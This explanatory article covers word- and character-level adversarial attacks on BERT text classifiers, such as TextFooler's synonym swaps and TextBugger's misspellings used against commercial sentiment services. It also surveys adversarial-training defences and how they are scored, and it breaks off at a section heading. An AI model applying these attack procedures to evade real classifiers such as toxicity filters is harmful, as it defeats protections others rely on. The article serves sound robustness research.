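# Adversarial training and prompt-tuning as defences for text classifiers, and how those defences are tested

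## What is a textual adversarial attack, and how is a defence scored?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", a comment "toxic" or "non-toxic", or a news item by topic. Classifiers do this well on ordinary text, but many fail when someone misspells a few words or replaces them with synonyms, even though a human reader would still give the same answer. A textual adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such changes, and the altered text is an adversarial example.

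Adversarial training, the best known of many defences, trains the classifier on inputs altered to make it err. Other defences adapt a model to a new kind of text, or have it answer by filling in a blank in a prompt. The scores used to rank these methods depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do and how failures are counted.

### From words to probabilities

Most experiments in this field use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its close relatives. BERT splits a text into words, and splits rarer words into smaller pieces. It then looks up an embedding for each one: a vector of numbers, 768 of them in the base version, that represents the word or piece. Twelve layers of computation combine these vectors, so that the numbers for each word come to depend on the words around it. A final layer produces one logit per class, a raw score that can take any value.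 The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Some methods divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and lowering it moves them towards 0 and 1. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same.

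Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. In standard fine-tuning, a developer turns it into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts words with a classification layer, which has one row of weights per class and random starting values. For AG News, a collection of news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology) with 120,000 training texts, the new layer needs 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, plus four constants. Training computes the loss −log *p* for each labelled text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and adjusts both the new weights and the roughly 110 million that came with BERT to lower the loss. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, made four passes over the data and picked the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that gave the best accuracy on held-out texts.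 Because the new layer starts with random weights, everything it encodes about "sports" has to come from the labelled examples. A model fine-tuned this way, with nothing added, is the undefended baseline for most comparisons.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a text and *y* its correct label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, accept an altered text *x′* as a valid adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

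*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and Sim(*x*, *x′*) ≥ ε

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score at which *x′* still counts as "the same text" as *x*. Most attacks compute Sim with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Sim is then the cosine of the angle between the vectors for *x* and *x′*, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The score is used in place of a human reader's judgement, and a passing score does not guarantee that the text has kept its meaning.

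Attacks on images can use a simpler rule, since a pixel can change by an amount too small to notice. In text, an attacker who changes "contrived" has to replace it with another word or a misspelling, and a reader can see the change. The attacker therefore searches a finite set of replacements, and the limits on that search determine how hard the test is.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the outputs. Each submission is called a query. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial sentiment service that returns confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" that add up to 1. Such services limit free use, so an attacker may have to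 pay for queries. Neither attacker is allowed to tamper with the model or its training data.

"Black-box" is a loose term here. The standard attacks need the classifier's confidence values as well as its predicted label, so some researchers call the setting "grey-box", as Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) point out in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. An attacker who sees only the label has a much harder job, because most trial edits leave the label unchanged and the attacker can't tell which of them helped.

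White-box access does not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) attacked a pre-BERT network that classified 90.5% of AG News texts correctly. When they used gradients to choose which words to misspell, accuracy fell to 48.5%. When they used the model's output scores instead, it fell to between 21.3% and 42.5%, depending on the rule for scoring words. They concluded that the gradient is probably a poor guide to a word's importance. However, this result applies to one crude way of using gradients, and a better white-box attack could be stronger.

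### TextFooler on one film review

TextFooler is the word-substitution attack that defence papers most often test against. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and includes this film review as an example: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack in this example targeted a recurrent network, an older design than BERT, but the procedure is the same for both.

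TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with the remaining text, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.70 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25. If a deletion changes the predicted label, the word's importance also includes the rise in the new label's score. A deletion that moved "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, and "positive" from 0.05 to 0.60, would score 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" from the list to avoid breaking the grammar.

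Next it takes the highest-ranked word and looks for synonyms. It uses a set of embeddings built so that synonyms lie close together, and collects up to 50 words whose cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.7. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. Each survivor goes into the sentence, and the Universal Sentence Encoder checks that the whole still resembles the original. Candidates that fail this check drop out. For the rest, the classifier's answer decides:

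- If at least one candidate flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops.
- If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

In the published example, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in the review, which changed the model's classification. The attack stops at the first success, so we can infer that no candidate it tried for the first two of those words was enough by itself. If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack has failed and the text counts in the model's favour.

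Much of the attack's success comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in AG News texts but chose them at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking.

TextFooler is also a greedy search: it chooses replacements one word at a time and never revises an earlier choice. The review has eight words that are not function words. With 50 candidates for each, plus the option of leaving the word unchanged, there are about 46 trillion versions of the sentence, and TextFooler would try at most about 400. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on accuracy under a perfect search, and a defence can raise it either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for this search to find.

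### Attacks that propose different changes

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) keep the two-stage plan but take substitutes from a second copy of BERT, which has not been fine-tuned. TextFooler's synonym list is the same whatever the sentence, so it can offer words that fit badly, whereas BERT proposes words that suit the context. To rank the words, the attack masks each one in turn and measures the drop in the correct label's logit. To find substitutes, it feeds the original sentence, unmasked, to the second BERT and takes the top predictions at each position. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as plausible a prediction, and the meaning would be lost. BERT's predictions mix synonyms with antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary.

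On AG News, BERT-Attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, using an average of 213 queries per text and changing 15.4% of the words. TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT with the same starting accuracy to 12.5%, using 357 queries and changing 22.0% of the words. BERT-Attack was somewhat stronger and needed considerably fewer queries, at least under the settings its designers chose.

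DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, adds typing errors to a text. It can swap two neighbouring letters, substitute one, delete one or insert one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". The word-level networks of the time had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one wrong letter could turn an important word into an unknown one. BERT splits rare words into pieces, which changes how the errors affect the classifier but does not remove the problem.

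DeepWordBug ranks the words in a text and misspells them from the top down until it reaches a limit on the number of character edits. It takes little computation because it does not test its edits as it goes. In the main experiments the limit was 30 edits, and AG News texts averaged about 41 words. The attack may therefore put a typo in about three words out of four, which is severe, and it is fair to doubt that a reader would barely notice. Gao and colleagues report that many texts already fooled the classifier with a limit of five.

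TextBugger combines character edits with word substitution, though it is often classed as a character attack. For each important word it generates five "bugs". Four are character edits: a space inside the word ("f oolish"), a missing letter ("folish"), two swapped letters ("fooilsh") and a look-alike character ("fo0lish"). The fifth replaces the word with a near neighbour ("silly"). The attack tries all five and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. On long documents it saves queries by first submitting each sentence separately to find those that most affect the classifier's prediction.

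In 2018, TextBugger's designers tested it on live commercial services, including the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, its success rate was 100% against both, and it changed only 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. On a collection of much shorter reviews, it succeeded 95.7% of the time against Amazon and 96.8% against Microsoft. In one review, edits to "Unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak" changed Amazon's result from 100% negative to 89% positive. The companies replied that they would fix the problem, so these figures may not describe their current services. Wang and Lin still used TextBugger, along with TextFooler, in their 2025 benchmark, partly because the standard software libraries contain no attack newer than 2021.

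### The scores, worked through on AG News

Defence papers often report five numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack runs. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. Query count is the average number of queries the attacker makes per text. Performance drop rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack.

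Li and colleagues report that undefended BERT has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News and an accuracy under TextFooler of 19.1%. (This is higher than the 12.5% in the original TextFooler paper, probably because their benchmark puts tighter limits on the attacker.) Belde and colleagues write the success rate as

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

which gives (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5 = 79.8%. The published success rate is 79.6%.

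The gap comes from using two different sets of texts. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set, which has 7,600 texts, and ran the attack on 1,000 texts drawn from it at random. An accuracy of 19.1% means that 191 of those 1,000 survived. For the success rate to be 79.6%, the 191 survivors must be 20.4% of the texts that BERT had right to begin with, which makes about 936. The sample then breaks down roughly like this:

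| What happened to the text | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| BERT had it wrong before any attack | 64 |
| The attack flipped a correct answer | 745 |
| BERT still had it right after the attack | 191 |

BERT's clean accuracy was about 93.6% on the sample, slightly below its 94.5% on the full set. A difference of that size is ordinary sampling variation, which also affects the more important score, accuracy under attack. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one defence is better than another. Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set, which reduces this margin and removes the mismatch in clean accuracy but requires many more queries.

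The performance drop rate comes from *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of attacks on the instructions that people give to large language models. It compared many tasks with different starting accuracies, and a fall of ten points means something different from 95% than from 60%. Hence a relative measure:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy)

For a classifier, the drop rate is the success-rate formula rearranged, and the two agree whenever both accuracies come from the same texts. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, TextFooler reduces one undefended model's accuracy on film reviews from 93.36% to 6.59%. That is a drop rate of 92.94%, which is also the success rate they report. A table that lists both measures therefore presents the same evidence twice. The measures differ in settings like that of *PromptRobust*, where an altered instruction can also turn wrong answers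 into right ones, and the drop rate can even be negative.

A relative measure can also make a weak model look robust. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, an undefended model on a set of commonsense questions has an attack success rate of only 19.4%, compared with 79.6% for BERT on AG News. But that model answers just 59.9% of the questions correctly before any attack and 48.2% after it. The two tasks are too different to compare fairly, and the low success rate alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong. It is safest to read clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together.

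Query counts need the most care to interpret. A higher count should mean that the model is harder to attack, but the count also grows with the length of the text, because ranking the words alone takes one query per word. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 357 queries on AG News and 4,403 on a set of fake-news articles about twenty times as long. The count also depends on the attack's design. Belde and colleagues cut the average from 425 to 362 on long film reviews, with almost the same success rate, by locating the important sentence before the important word. Papers also calculate the average differently. Li and colleagues describe theirs simply as the average number of times the attacker queries the model, while Belde and colleagues count only successful attacks. Failed attacks usually run to the end of the word list, so leaving them out lowers the average, especially for a model with a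 good defence.

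## How does adversarial training work when the input is made of words?

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers a classifier's loss on texts as people wrote them. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each text that an attacker could produce. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered texts that an attacker may make from *x*, and let *θ* stand for the model's weights. The objective is then

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) ]

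where *L* is the loss, *y* is the correct label and E is the average over the training texts. The inner step (max) searches for the altered text with the highest loss, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Once the weights have changed, a different altered text may be the worst one, so training has to repeat the search many times.

### Why the inner step is hard for text

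Adversarial training comes from work on images, where the inner step is fairly easy. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel to make the model do worse, and a small step in that direction gives another valid image. In a text, the gradient at the embedding of "contrived" also gives a direction, but a small step that way ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word. An attacker has to move to another word's embedding, which is farther away. The gradient only describes how the loss changes close to "contrived", so it may be a poor guide to the loss at the new word.

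The alternative is to try actual replacements, and there are far too many of them. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count the altered versions of a text with *N* words and *M* substitutes for each word as

(*M* + 1)ᴺ − 1

Each position can hold the original word or one of its *M* substitutes, and the −1 excludes the unaltered text. With four substitutes per word, a 10-word sentence has nearly 10 million altered versions and a 20-word sentence has about 95 trillion.

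Nobody can compute the true maximum loss over a set of that size. A greedy attack like TextFooler finds a text with a high loss instead, but even this is slow. Yoo and Qi found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds each. At that speed, a single pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days, and the resulting texts would start to go out of date as soon as training resumed.

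Some defenders still generate adversarial texts for training and reduce computation elsewhere. Others perturb the word embeddings instead of the words, either in any direction or only within the region that a word's synonyms span.

### Training on adversarial texts

Adversarial data augmentation takes the least computation because it runs the search only once. The developer fine-tunes a classifier, attacks it on its own training texts, keeps each altered text that changes the prediction, and gives it the label of the original. The developer then trains a new model on the original and altered texts together. This only approximates the min-max objective, because the altered texts were chosen for fooling the first model and may not be the hardest ones for the second.

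In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. However, the developer has to pick an attack in advance, and the extra texts cover a tiny part of the search space.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, tried to fill in some of the gaps with mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two examples. Later papers call their method MixADA. It makes a blended example from texts *i* and *j* as follows:

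*x̂* = *λx*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*x*ⱼ

*ŷ* = *λy*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*y*ⱼ

Here *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.7, blending a negative text *i* with a positive text *j* gives the label "70% negative, 30% positive". Words can't be averaged, so the method blends the vectors inside BERT, at layer 7, 9 or 12. The pair can be two original texts, two adversarial ones, or one of each. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that training only on clean texts and training only on adversarial ones are the two extremes of blending a text with its own adversarial version. It uses this link to justify blending adapters, which are small trainable modules, as well as data.

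MixADA's first results were much stronger with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, than with BERT itself. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 6.35% with no defence, 12.50% with plain augmentation and 51.84% with MixADA. With BERT, the better of two MixADA versions reached only 17.42%. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT, plain augmentation and MixADA both scored 19.0% on IMDB under TextFooler, and plain augmentation did better on AG News under all three attacks.

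Another problem is that such methods are usually tested against the same attack that generated their training examples, as in Si and colleagues' work. Yoo and Qi call success of this kind "hardly surprising", and they tested their own method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), against attacks not used in training.

A2T makes the search fast enough to repeat during training. It ranks words using their gradients, which all come from one forward and one backward pass through the model, rather than by deleting words one at a time. Each word's score is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Gao and colleagues had found gradients a poor guide to importance in an older network, but Yoo and Qi cite a later comparison in which gradient ranking was competitive with deletion. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller network that needs a tenth of the memory, and looks up synonyms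 in a precomputed list. It takes 5,988 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, about a third of TextFooler's time.

The training schedule saves more time. The model trains for one pass on the clean data and then for three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, A2T attacks the current model until it has generated new examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. The loss on these examples counts as much as the loss on the clean ones. On IMDB, 20% gave a more robust model than any larger share that Yoo and Qi tried.

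The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, so a larger fall is better. MR is a set of one-sentence film reviews, Yelp is a set of business reviews, and SNLI is a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. BAE takes its substitute words from BERT, while PWWS and PSO each use a different dictionary of word meanings.

| Attack used in the test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
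|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

On IMDB the protection clearly carried over to attacks not used in training, but on the other datasets it mostly did not. TextFooler still succeeded on about nine out of ten MR texts, and on Yelp it succeeded slightly more often against the defended model than against the undefended one. Several of the other changes are only a point or so, too small to tell from chance with about 1,000 test texts. One likely reason for the weak protection is that A2T is a mild attack, so training on its examples does little to prepare a model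 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi gave A2T strict limits to keep the altered texts natural, and it fooled undefended BERT on only 20.9% of MR texts, compared with 91.6% for TextFooler.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT, as BERT-Attack does. This version lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI, while the synonym version raised it slightly in six of eight cases. They attribute the drop to BERT's substitutes, which can change a sentence's meaning. If "terrible" becomes "wonderful" and the label stays "negative", the model learns from a wrong label. Developers can use A2T without rebuilding it, because the open-source library TextAttack includes it, according to the library's documentation page *Making Vanilla Adversarial Training of NLP Models Feasible!*

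It is possible to go further and attack the model afresh for every batch of training texts. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, built an attack fast enough to do this with BERT. It works on many texts in parallel and repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to find the direction in which the vector for the whole text should move to raise the loss.
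2. Pick the word whose embedding has the largest gradient.
3. Get replacements from BERT and discard those too far from the original word in meaning.
4. Choose the replacement that moves the text's vector furthest in the desired direction.

Meng and colleagues used the attack in two stages of training. In the first, which needs no labels, the model learns to give a text and its altered copy similar vectors. The second is adversarial training. Using both stages made the model more robust than adversarial training alone.

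### Perturbing the embeddings

If the altered input does not have to be a real text, the inner step becomes much easier. Let *X* be the embeddings of a text, stacked into a matrix with one row per word or word piece. Let *δ* be a matrix of the same size, which holds the changes. The objective becomes

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*), *y*) ]

The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the whole change. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of every number in *δ*. The cap *ε* limits that size. Every *δ* under the cap is allowed, so the search can follow the gradient as it does for images.

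The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the inner step climbs, because it is looking for a high loss.) It starts from a small or zero *δ* and repeats the update

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *δ*ₜ + *α* · *g*ₜ / ‖*g*ₜ‖ )

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to *δ*ₜ. Dividing it by its norm gives a vector of length 1, so each step has length *α*. The projection Π leaves the perturbation unchanged if it is within the cap, and shrinks it to length *ε* if it is not. After *K* steps, training updates the model's weights using the final *δ*. PGD needs *K* forward and backward passes to find the perturbation, whereas ordinary training needs only one pass per update.

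*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) made better use of those passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for *δ* can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. PGD uses only the weight gradient from the last step, while FreeLB averages the weight gradients from every step and updates the weights once at the end. This is like training on a batch *K* times larger, in which each text appears several times with perturbations ranging from mild to severe. An earlier method, FreeAT, had the drawback of updating the weights after every step, so each perturbation came from a version of the model that had already changed.

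Zhu and colleagues designed their adversarial training method, FreeLB, to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. In image classifiers, by contrast, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on normal images.

Much of the later work had the same focus, and Meng and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best-known embedding methods had not been tested against actual attacks. *TAVAT* (token-aware virtual adversarial training, 2020) aims for finer perturbations by taking account of individual tokens, meaning words and word pieces. InfoBERT (2020) also trains on perturbed embeddings under a norm cap. When Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against these methods on AG News, accuracy under attack was 24.8% for PGD, 31.0% for TAVAT, 31.6% for FreeLB and 31.8% for InfoBERT. These were modest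 gains over undefended BERT's 19.1%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case.

### How far a perturbation can travel

Li and colleagues put these modest results down to perturbations that were too small. Two settings control the size: the cap *ε* and the number of steps. The effect of the steps follows from the update rule. Each step adds a vector of length *α*, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

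‖*δ*ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖*δ*ₜ‖ + *α*

If the perturbation starts at zero, its length after *t* steps satisfies ‖*δ*ₜ‖ ≤ *tα*. It reaches this limit only if every step points in the same direction. With *α* = 0.03, the default in the library that Li and colleagues released, the perturbation's length is at most 0.15 after 5 steps and 0.9 after 30. A random start of length 0.05 would raise these limits to 0.20 and 0.95.

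The formula defines the norm so that all the words in a text share this distance. If a change of size 0.9 were spread evenly over 36 word pieces, each piece would move by 0.9 / √36 = 0.15.

The tighter of the two settings decides how far the search can go. With *α* = 0.03 and a cap of 0.01, the very first step overshoots. The projection pulls it back, and later steps can change the direction of the perturbation but cannot make it larger. With a cap of 1, the projection has nothing to do before step 34. Li and colleagues varied the cap on AG News and measured accuracy under two attacks:

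| Cap *ε* | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The last two rows are identical, as expected if the perturbation never reached 1. Under TextFooler, a looser cap on the perturbation helped both methods a lot. FreeLB rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, while its clean accuracy fell by only half a point. Under BERT-Attack, the looser cap helped PGD but not FreeLB.

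FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's cap on the size of the perturbation and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Under TextFooler, its accuracy was 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, where undefended BERT scored 10.3%. On IMDB it beat FreeLB by at least 15 points under all three attacks in the benchmark. On AG News under BERT-Attack, however, it scored 41.8% to FreeLB's 43.9%.

More steps help only up to a point. Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and uncapped PGD. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that a short search covers too little of the embedding space to prepare the model for a strong attack, while a long one produces examples so unlike the originals that training on them harms the model. Zhu and colleagues also cite image research in which PGD training with few steps left the loss surface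 so twisted that stronger attacks could still break the model.

*Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from an overlapping group, complicates the case for FreeLB++. It tested defences against TextFooler with and without limits on the changes the attack could make. With limits, PGD had higher accuracy under attack than FreeLB++ on AG News (50.03% to 47.60%), but FreeLB++ had higher accuracy on IMDB (48.20% to 40.73%). Without limits, accuracy on IMDB was only 15.80% for FreeLB++ and 8.53% for undefended BERT. Most of the protection on long reviews therefore depended on the limits.

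Xu and colleagues also proposed perturbing the model's weights along with the embeddings. To find weights that still work well when they change slightly, each training step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss and computes the training gradient from there. On IMDB, this raised accuracy to 58.40% with the limits and 35.97% without them. On AG News, accuracy was 50.70% with the limits, about the same as with plain PGD.

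The limit of *tα* also helps explain a 2025 result from Wang and Lin, who tested PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Under TextFooler, undefended BERT had 6.59% accuracy, and the three defences scored 8.73%, 8.57% and 10.71% respectively. Wang and Lin set a cap of 1, but with a starting size of 0.05 and 5 steps of length 0.03, the perturbations could not grow beyond about 0.20, so the cap had no effect. They also ran the attacks at default settings, without the extra limits that Li and colleagues had imposed. The result is good evidence that short searches give little protection against an unrestricted attacker. It is weaker evidence about FreeLB++, which they did not test.

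### Staying within a word's synonyms

PGD and FreeLB let an embedding move in any direction, including many that lead towards no plausible replacement. Another group of methods keeps each word within the region that its synonyms span. If a word and its synonyms have embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ, the allowed points are

*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ

where the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. This region is the convex hull of the embeddings. Putting all the weight on one synonym gives that synonym exactly, and spreading it out gives a point in between.

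*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduced a method of this kind called adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC). The paper justifies using the convex hull with three requirements. The region should contain every allowed substitute, or the model will be unprepared for some of them. It should contain as little else as possible, because needlessly severe perturbations hinder learning. It should also be continuous and convex, so that a gradient search can move through it.

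Some earlier defences enclosed the synonyms in a box, which is larger than necessary. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a word at (0, 0) had synonyms at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The convex hull is the triangle between these points. The smallest box around them is a square with twice the area, and it includes the corner (1, 1), which no mixture of the three words can produce.

ASCC searches for the mixture of synonyms that most increases the loss and trains the model on it. A mixture of half "silly" and half "foolish" is not a word, so ASCC adds a term that favours mixtures with most of their weight on a few words. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) describes this as encouraging the perturbation to point to an actual word.

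DNE, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), trains within the same kind of region. Unlike ASCC, it classifies many randomly perturbed copies of each text at prediction time and combines the answers. Li and colleagues used 100 copies for each AG News text and 16 for each IMDB review, and averaged the logits.

ASCC and DNE did not do especially well in the benchmark. On AG News under the TextFooler attack, ASCC scored 28.2% and DNE 28.7%, both below ordinary FreeLB. ASCC also lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB. Both methods do much better when the defender trains with the attacker's own synonym list, but a real defender would rarely have it.

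Nguyen and Luu found that how well a defence works also depends heavily on the model. On Yelp under TextFooler, DNE raised BERT's accuracy from 10.5% to 31.2% and RoBERTa's from 20.1% to 64.0%. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp a little but lowered RoBERTa's from 20.1% to 8.6%. These results are so uneven that it is hard to recommend ASCC without testing it on the exact model and data it is meant to protect.

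### Does it matter that a perturbed embedding is not a word?

All the embedding methods face the objection that an attacker can only send real text. A model could learn to resist attacks at points in the embedding space that match no real text, and remain just as vulnerable to synonym swaps. Wang and Lin report that researchers often blame this mismatch for the limited success of PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT.

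Zhu and colleagues had argued the opposite, calling an adversary that works on embeddings "strictly stronger" than one that works on text because it can make changes that no choice of words allows. Such an adversary can move an embedding in more directions, but it may not move it as far. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" moves the embedding the full distance between the two words. If the perturbations used in training are smaller than that distance, the swap lies outside the region the model trained on. The embedding adversary is strictly stronger only if its region contains the swaps that a text attacker would make.

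The results fit this reading better than the simple form of the objection. FreeLB++ trains without synonyms, on points that mostly match no word, yet its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 32 points higher than undefended BERT's. ASCC and DNE, which stay close to real synonyms, gained 9 or 10 points in the same test. Loosening the cap on PGD and FreeLB, which allows points even less like real words, raised their accuracy under TextFooler. A perturbed embedding seems able to usefully stand in for a word swap without matching a real word, as long as it is about as disruptive.

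A finding by Nguyen and Luu makes this less surprising. They looked at the vectors that language models compute for whole texts and found that those of adversarial texts tend to fall outside the region where those of natural texts lie. Texts made of real words can therefore also produce unusual vectors, so training on unusual points may be reasonable preparation. This is an inference, because their finding concerns the vectors for whole texts, while FreeLB++ perturbs the embeddings at the input.

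FreeLB's lack of improvement under BERT-Attack is still a reason for caution. On AG News, the protection from large perturbations depended on the source of the substitutes. This suggests that the protection is not equal in all directions, and that some of what the model learns may suit one style of replacement more than another.

### What the training costs

Wang and Lin timed the training of RoBERTa with each defence, using 5 steps. On SST-2, PGD took 6.3 times as long as normal fine-tuning, TAVAT 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.6 times. PGD's figure is about what one would expect from five passes to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. Across datasets, the ratio for PGD ranged from 4.1 on a set of questions about social situations to 10.2 on a set of sentence pairs, and the ratio for FreeLB ranged from 2.2 to 3.1.

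If training time grows in proportion to the number of steps, FreeLB++'s 30 steps would take about six times as long as 5, or roughly 16 times as long as normal fine-tuning on SST-2. The slowest part of A2T is the search for adversarial texts. At 6 seconds per review, attacking 4,000 IMDB reviews before each adversarial pass takes nearly seven hours on the hardware that Yoo and Qi used. The actual time would be longer, because failed attacks don't count towards the 20% target.

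A developer does this extra work once, and the finished classifier runs as fast as an undefended one. But DNE has to classify every perturbed copy each time someone submits a text, which means 100 classifications per text with the AG News setting.

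## Which defences work against misspellings and other character changes?

PGD and similar methods prepare a model for one embedding moving to a new position, but a typing error can change how many embeddings the model receives. BERT has a fixed list of about 30,000 word pieces. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into those pieces, builds any word missing from the list out of the longest pieces that fit. "Beautiful" is common enough to be a single piece, with an embedding learned from the many training sentences that contain it. "Beuatiful" is not on the list, so the tokenizer might split it into, for example, "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". The model then receives four embeddings, all learned from other words, and none of them means anything like "beautiful".

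In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) show that a single character swap can change a classifier's prediction for the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" from positive to negative. They attacked SST-2 reviews by trying every allowed single-character edit until one changed the prediction. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and to 24.6% with two. The accuracy of an older word-level network fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%.

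BERT does not cope better than the older network, even though it can still use the intact parts of a misspelt word. The older network gives almost every misspelling of "beautiful" the same "unknown" embedding, so the attacker has few different inputs to try. With BERT, nearly every misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can try them all. Adding a letter did the most damage, and swapping two neighbouring letters did the least.

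### Correcting the spelling first

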